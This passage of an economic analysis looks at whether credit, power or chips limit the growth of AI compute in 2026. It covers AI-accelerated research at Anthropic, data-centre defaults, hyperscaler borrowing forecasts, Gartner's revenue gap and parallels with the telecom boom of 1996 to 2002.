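If those findings are right, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that because algorithms are only one source of better models, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much effective labour, and perhaps ten times by now, since the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

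In the paper's appendix formula, slower compute growth has a smaller effect if research labour grows tenfold a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, halving its logarithmic growth rate would then cut horizon growth by about 28%, compared with about 43% when labour grows 1.6× a year. Even with that cut, horizons would grow slightly faster than with full compute growth and only human researchers. Labour would have to rise tenfold every year, because a single jump would have only a temporary effect.

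Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not compute for experiments. Researchers who can write code ten times as fast have more ideas to test, so their employer has reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If both inputs rise together, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

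This argument assumes that extra compute stays equally easy to get. According to Barlark, AI would deserve credit for the full 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5× with every doubling. That increase seems steep for a company that could raise money as easily as Anthropic did in 2026, but it might not be for a developer whose lenders had withdrawn.

Tadepalli's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a financing delay would slow software progress. If a developer ends up with half the R&D compute it planned, progress slows by about 27%, and the developer would need about 76% more research labour to make up the difference. If AI multiplied the developer's research labour by ten, progress would be 3.5 times as fast with no additional compute and ten times as fast with ten times the compute. AI labour can therefore more than offset a moderate shortage of chips, but the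 same shortage reduces progress by more in absolute terms when researchers are more productive.

AI systems that do research also need chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. A developer short of compute would have to divide it between running more of these systems and testing what they propose. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency might come from a handful of changes that work better in larger training runs, so holding back training compute could also slow apparent progress in software.

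METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which weighs against a hard limit from compute. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also had ample money for chips during that period. The paper's second equation is probably wrong for late 2026, because labour does matter and AI has made it much cheaper, so the paper probably overstates the delay from a given slowdown in compute. The first equation doesn't depend on who does the research, and it still implies that a developer with a smaller training run will have a weaker model than it otherwise could.

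### What happens to a failed owner's chips

When a data-centre owner goes bankrupt, its chips can still train models. In the stock equation, a default leaves K almost unchanged and lowers I. Lenders usually have the best chance of recovering their money if they find another user quickly, since the chips lose value every month.

The new user could pay far less than the old one. By Foxconn's figures, electricity is only about a seventh of a gigawatt site's yearly cost, and depreciation is the rest. Lenders who have seized the site can't recover what the first owner paid for the hardware, so they gain from any rent that covers electricity, staff and maintenance. Rents could fall by well over half before switching the chips off made sense.

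Capacity has already moved from one developer to another without a default. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Clawdbytes (2026), an AI-written digest. Colossus 1, which xAI built to compete with companies like Anthropic, has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

A transfer after a default would be slower. American bankruptcy law generally stops lenders from seizing a company's assets once the company files for bankruptcy. A chip lender may also need the consent of the building's owner, and TPUs probably have fewer possible users than Nvidia's chips. The chips may sit idle for some months, but they don't have to, because the company can keep operating while the court sorts out its debts.

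When a company fails, its unfinished projects fare worse than its finished ones. Suppose a neocloud fails with 200 megawatts in operation, racks on order for another 200 and an empty site planned for 600. A stronger company can rent the working chips within months. While chips are scarce, the supplier can sell the racks to another buyer, but that buyer still needs a powered building to put them in. Work on the empty site stops until a new owner raises the money, which is harder when lenders have just seen the previous owner fail.

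A wave of defaults could at first bring more compute to a developer with cash. Many owners would be looking for tenants at once, so rents would fall and the developer could make its next training run larger than planned. The shortage would come two or three years later, when the sites that nobody financed would have opened.

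## Whether credit, power or chips limits growth

A data centre needs money, a site with power, and chips. The binding limit is the input that would add capacity now if the developer had more of it. In its simplest form:

new capacity = the smallest of (money ÷ cost per gigawatt, powered sites, chips)

with sites and chips both measured in gigawatts. Suppose a developer has $100 billion, powered sites for 3 gigawatts and chips for 2. At Epoch AI's price of $44 billion per gigawatt, the money would pay for about 2.3 gigawatts, so chips are the binding limit. If the supplier delivers chips for another half gigawatt, the developer can use only about 0.3 of it before the money runs out. Nandlall (2026), in *The AI infrastructure supercycle*, argues that the bottleneck in AI infrastructure always moves like this.

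The formula is too strict in one respect, because money can buy some of the other inputs. A gigawatt costs roughly $10–15 billion a year to use, so a developer should usually buy its own gas plant, for perhaps $2–3 billion, if that would let it open a gigawatt site a year earlier. A company with plenty of cash can therefore get around a slow grid connection that would stop a financially weaker company, as long as turbines are available.

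### What each limit would look like

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The last column adds weak demand, which is easy to confuse with tight credit.

| Sign | Credit binds | Power binds | Chips bind | Demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates for AI borrowers | Rise, or lenders refuse | Steady for projects with power | Steady for projects with chips | Rise |
| Rents for installed chips | High | High | High | Fall |
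| Powered sites without chips | Common, because owners can't pay for chips | Rare | Common, until chips arrive | Common |
| Chip orders | Buyers cancel for lack of money | Buyers delay delivery | Another buyer takes any cancelled order | Buyers cancel |

In late 2026 the first sign suggested that credit was limiting growth, as yields on riskier AI debt had risen far more than government yields. Rents suggested that demand was not weak, since Anthropic was paying significantly more for short-term compute than for capacity under long contracts. The other two signs, empty powered sites and cancelled orders, would help distinguish a credit limit from a shortage of power or chips, but there is little public data on either.

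### The case that finance does not bind yet

In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's computing deals that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. It reasoned that if lenders were willing to back Anthropic when it was small, they should back it after its revenue has grown about fivefold. Epoch AI also thinks that other AI companies, like Anthropic, won't have to raise the full cost of their capacity.

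Epoch AI's argument has two weaknesses: it predates the tightening of credit in the autumn, and it rests on one developer with unusually fast growth. It has held up well for Anthropic, which arranged a larger chip deal in October and completed a record share sale in November. OpenAI may be a harder test because it expects to spend far more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030.

Revenue gives a rough ceiling on what a developer can afford. One estimate from an online forum is that an AI developer with $100 billion of yearly revenue could pay for about 5 gigawatts. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, compute would take half to three quarters of its revenue. Anthropic's share in the third quarter was 58%, so the assumption looks reasonable. The table applies the same ratio to more recent figures:

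| Case | Yearly revenue | Affordable capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 3.4 GW |
| Anthropic, after two more quarters of 47% growth | $147 billion | 7.3 GW |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2026 | $36 billion | 1.8 GW |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2030 | $350 billion | 17.5 GW |

The forum estimate also showed that, on trend, a single training system would need about 5 gigawatts in 2028. If that were half of a developer's capacity, the developer would need about $200 billion of revenue. Anthropic would have to triple its sales in two years, which is slower than its recent growth. OpenAI would need investors to cover the shortfall for longer.

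Higher interest rates alone probably wouldn't stop either company. An increase of three percentage points would add only around 10% to the cost of using a gigawatt site. The largest hyperscalers could absorb higher rates even more easily. Brill cites a projection that their EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it.

### How much they plan to borrow

Goldman Sachs forecast $420 billion of hyperscaler debt in 2027, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026). It reached this figure by assuming that investment-grade bonds would cover 35% of a forecast of nearly $1.2 trillion in capital expenditure at Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. The share was 26% in 2025 and should be about 33% in 2026.

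Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, used the same method to extrapolate an unofficial figure of about $340 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. Papai assumed that debt would cover 37.5% of only $930 billion of capital expenditure, and included chip makers among the borrowers. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from their forecasts of how much the companies will build.

Both forecasts estimate how much companies will want to borrow, not whether lenders will supply it. Suppose investors bought only $250 billion of these bonds in 2027, the amount Goldman expects for 2026. The companies would be $170 billion short, the price of nearly four gigawatts of computing capacity. If they made up none of it from shares, leases or savings, their capital expenditure would still rise from Goldman's estimate of $750 billion in 2026 to about $1.03 trillion, an increase of 37% instead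 of 60%.

Finding buyers may be harder than the totals suggest. Papai counts only about $45 billion of hyperscalers' and chip makers' bonds coming due in 2027 and 2028, so investors will get little money back to reinvest in new ones. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates that five hyperscalers and Nvidia have issued about $320 billion of debt so far in 2026, including debt of data-centre vehicles. Adjusted for maturity, the long-term debt they issued equalled 68% of the US Treasury's new long-term borrowing over the same period.

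Lenders have also become more worried. Lichtenberg reports that the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October, and 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. According to Mills, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed in October that the bank was tightening credit. The survey and Dimon's statement are better evidence of a limit on the supply of credit than the borrowing forecasts, though neither measures that limit.

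### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, estimates that owners of AI data centres will need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital expenditure, financing costs and a 12% return on their investment. Gartner expects them to earn no more than $3.6 trillion.

Two assumptions produce most of the gap. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner credits at most 30% of AI revenue to the infrastructure. Gartner puts that share at $3.6 trillion, so it seems to expect about $12 trillion of AI revenue in total, and owners would need 71% of the total to break even on these terms. Anthropic already spends nearly 60% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. The average across companies could be lower, because software companies that resell AI keep part of what customers pay, but the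 right share is hard to know.

The gap also depends on an assumption about timing, because Gartner compares spending through 2030 with revenue through 2030, although a chip bought in 2030 will earn most of its revenue later. Hong puts the spending at $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. If annual spending rises steadily to $1.9 trillion in 2030 and all the equipment lasts five years, owners will have used up only about $3.5 trillion of it by the end of that year. Adding the $1 trillion that Gartner's total implies for financing and returns brings the amount to $4.5 trillion, which reduces the gap to about $1 trillion, not counting electricity and other running costs.

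Gartner also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion on rented AI computing in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030. The 2027 figure looks low, because Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by autumn 2026 and OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for the year. However, Gartner may define the market more narrowly.

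So the $4.9 trillion is a poor estimate of likely losses, but it shows how much revenue has to grow for current spending plans to pay off. Lenders who take it seriously have a reason to cut back before 2030.

### Power, chips and memory

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The increase equals 53 gigawatts of continuous demand, or about 11 gigawatts added each year.

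Developers' plans are much larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. At an average load of 70%, those sites would use about 1,120 terawatt-hours a year. That is nearly as much as all the world's data centres would use in 2032 if the agency's trend continued two more years. Either the agency's projection is far too low, or many of the planned sites will open late or never.

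There are already signs of a power shortage. In December 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, bought 6.6 gigawatts less generating capacity for 2027–28 than its reliability target required, largely because of data centres. Local opposition makes new connections harder to get. RegLayer counted 47 delayed, withdrawn or blocked projects, and opponents held a nationwide protest against data centres in July 2026.

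Chips are scarce too. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centres in the fiscal quarter ending in April 2026, a rate of about $300 billion a year. At $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, that would equip at least 10 gigawatts a year, close to the yearly growth in power use that the International Energy Agency expects. Google's and Amazon's chips add to the total, while some new chips replace old ones. Chip and power supplies are close enough that a few late power plants, or one year of high chip output, could change which one limits growth.

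Memory may be the tightest part of the chip supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in large volumes. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their 2026 output by late 2025. A new memory factory takes years to build, so a developer with more money can outbid its competitors but can't quickly increase the total supply.

### How one shortage causes another

Lenders care about power because a site without it earns no rent. When the power supply for Oracle's New Mexico campus ran late, investors also sold bonds for other data centres that Oracle will rent. Reuters reports that analysts at Baird think construction delays or local moratoriums could affect both Oracle and CoreWeave. If lenders respond by asking every developer to keep a year's interest in reserve, a building loan at 8% leaves about 8% less money for construction, even at sites with no power problem.

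Weak credit can also prevent a developer from getting a power connection. In 2025, Ohio regulators allowed the utility AEP Ohio to charge large new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the requests that disappeared were probably speculative, but a developer with real plans and little credit could also have trouble making such a commitment.

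The chip shortage eases credit by making chips better collateral. When the shortage ends, credit could tighten just as chips become easier to buy.

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck* is a sponsored article in The Information, based on a panel from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three neoclouds sell computing and need to raise money, so they have an interest in the title's claim. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, put it more carefully, saying that the difficulty can be less about capital than about "choreography", because data centres take years to build and customers arrive much faster.

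### The telecommunications boom

The last American investment boom of this kind began after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone markets to competition. New carriers borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and equipment makers lent them money to buy equipment. By 2000 Lucent, the largest American supplier, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales.

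Winstar, a wireless carrier, shows how that support could end. Lucent had agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, but in April 2001 refused a further $90 million, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Global Crossing filed in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom filed that July with $107 billion of reported assets, making it the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time. Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*, points out that lenders collected first. Even so, WorldCom's bondholders recovered only about 36 cents on the dollar. Investment by American telecommunications companies fell from more than $110 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003.

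Demand for fibre capacity had grown quickly, but supply had grown faster. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. After the crash, carriers were using less than 5% of the long-distance fibre. Much of the rest later carried video and cloud services, often for new owners who had bought it cheaply. In 2003, for example, a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing.

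The Federal Reserve draws the comparison itself and expects that AI investment may soon outpace the telecommunications cycle, according to 樊.

| | Telecommunications, 1996–2002 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of US GDP | about 1.1% a year | 3.63% a year, forecast for 2025–2032 |
| Support from suppliers | Lucent's loans, about a quarter of yearly sales | One Nvidia guarantee of up to $105 billion, about a third of yearly sales |
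| Life of the assets | Decades for fibre | About 4–6 years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Buyers' cash flow | Weak at many new carriers | Strong at most hyperscalers, weak at neoclouds |
| Use of capacity | Less than 5% of long-distance fibre after the crash | High, with extra charges for short-term compute |

The GDP shares come from Van Nieuwerburgh's research, which 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. The AI figure assumes that developers build everything in the forecast. If they built a third of it, the share would be close to that of the telecommunications boom.

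The parallel with the telecom boom is strong for supplier lending. Nvidia's and Broadcom's promises support borrowers who buy their chips, as Lucent's loans supported buyers of its equipment, and those promises would be hardest to keep in a slump. Better algorithms could also let customers do the same work with fewer chips, as better optics let telecom companies carry the same traffic over fewer fibers.

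The comparison with the new carriers is weaker for the main buyers, because most of those carriers never had operating cash flow on the same scale. The St. Louis Fed studied ten large technology companies and found that data-centre builders were relying more on debt as their investment approached their operating cash flow, while chip makers funded expansion internally, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). CoreWeave, which doesn't earn enough to cover its interest, looks much more like the carriers.

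A bust would be worse for AI lenders than it was for fibre lenders because chips lose their value faster. Fibre could sit unused for ten years and still be useful, but a chip left idle for three years would lose most of its value. Only the buildings and power connections, about a third of a site's cost, would keep their value as fibre did. High use in 2026 is reassuring about existing chips, but much less so about sites that will open in 2028.

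### Which limit binds for whom

For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, power and chips are the most plausible limits on growth through 2027. These companies can pay higher interest rates, sell shares or buy their own generators, and their budgets would grow strongly even if the bond market were flat. Credit could slow them later, especially if shareholders object to several years of negative free cash flow. Oracle's lower credit rating puts it among the weaker borrowers. Anthropic is closer to the first four companies for now because of the money it raised in November.

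Independent developers need power before anything else. Once they have power and a tenant, credit becomes the more likely limit, especially while the building is unfinished. SB Energy is probably in this position, and OpenAI's capacity for 2028 and beyond depends partly on companies like it.

Credit already limits the growth of neoclouds that don't have investment-grade customers. Even CoreWeave, which does have such customers, has ruled out issuing more unsecured bonds at current yields. But as long as chips are scarce, hyperscalers will buy most of the chips that neoclouds can't afford, so tight credit affects who owns the new capacity more than how much is built. Credit would start to limit the total if chip makers couldn't find other buyers, or if powered sites stood empty while rents stayed high.
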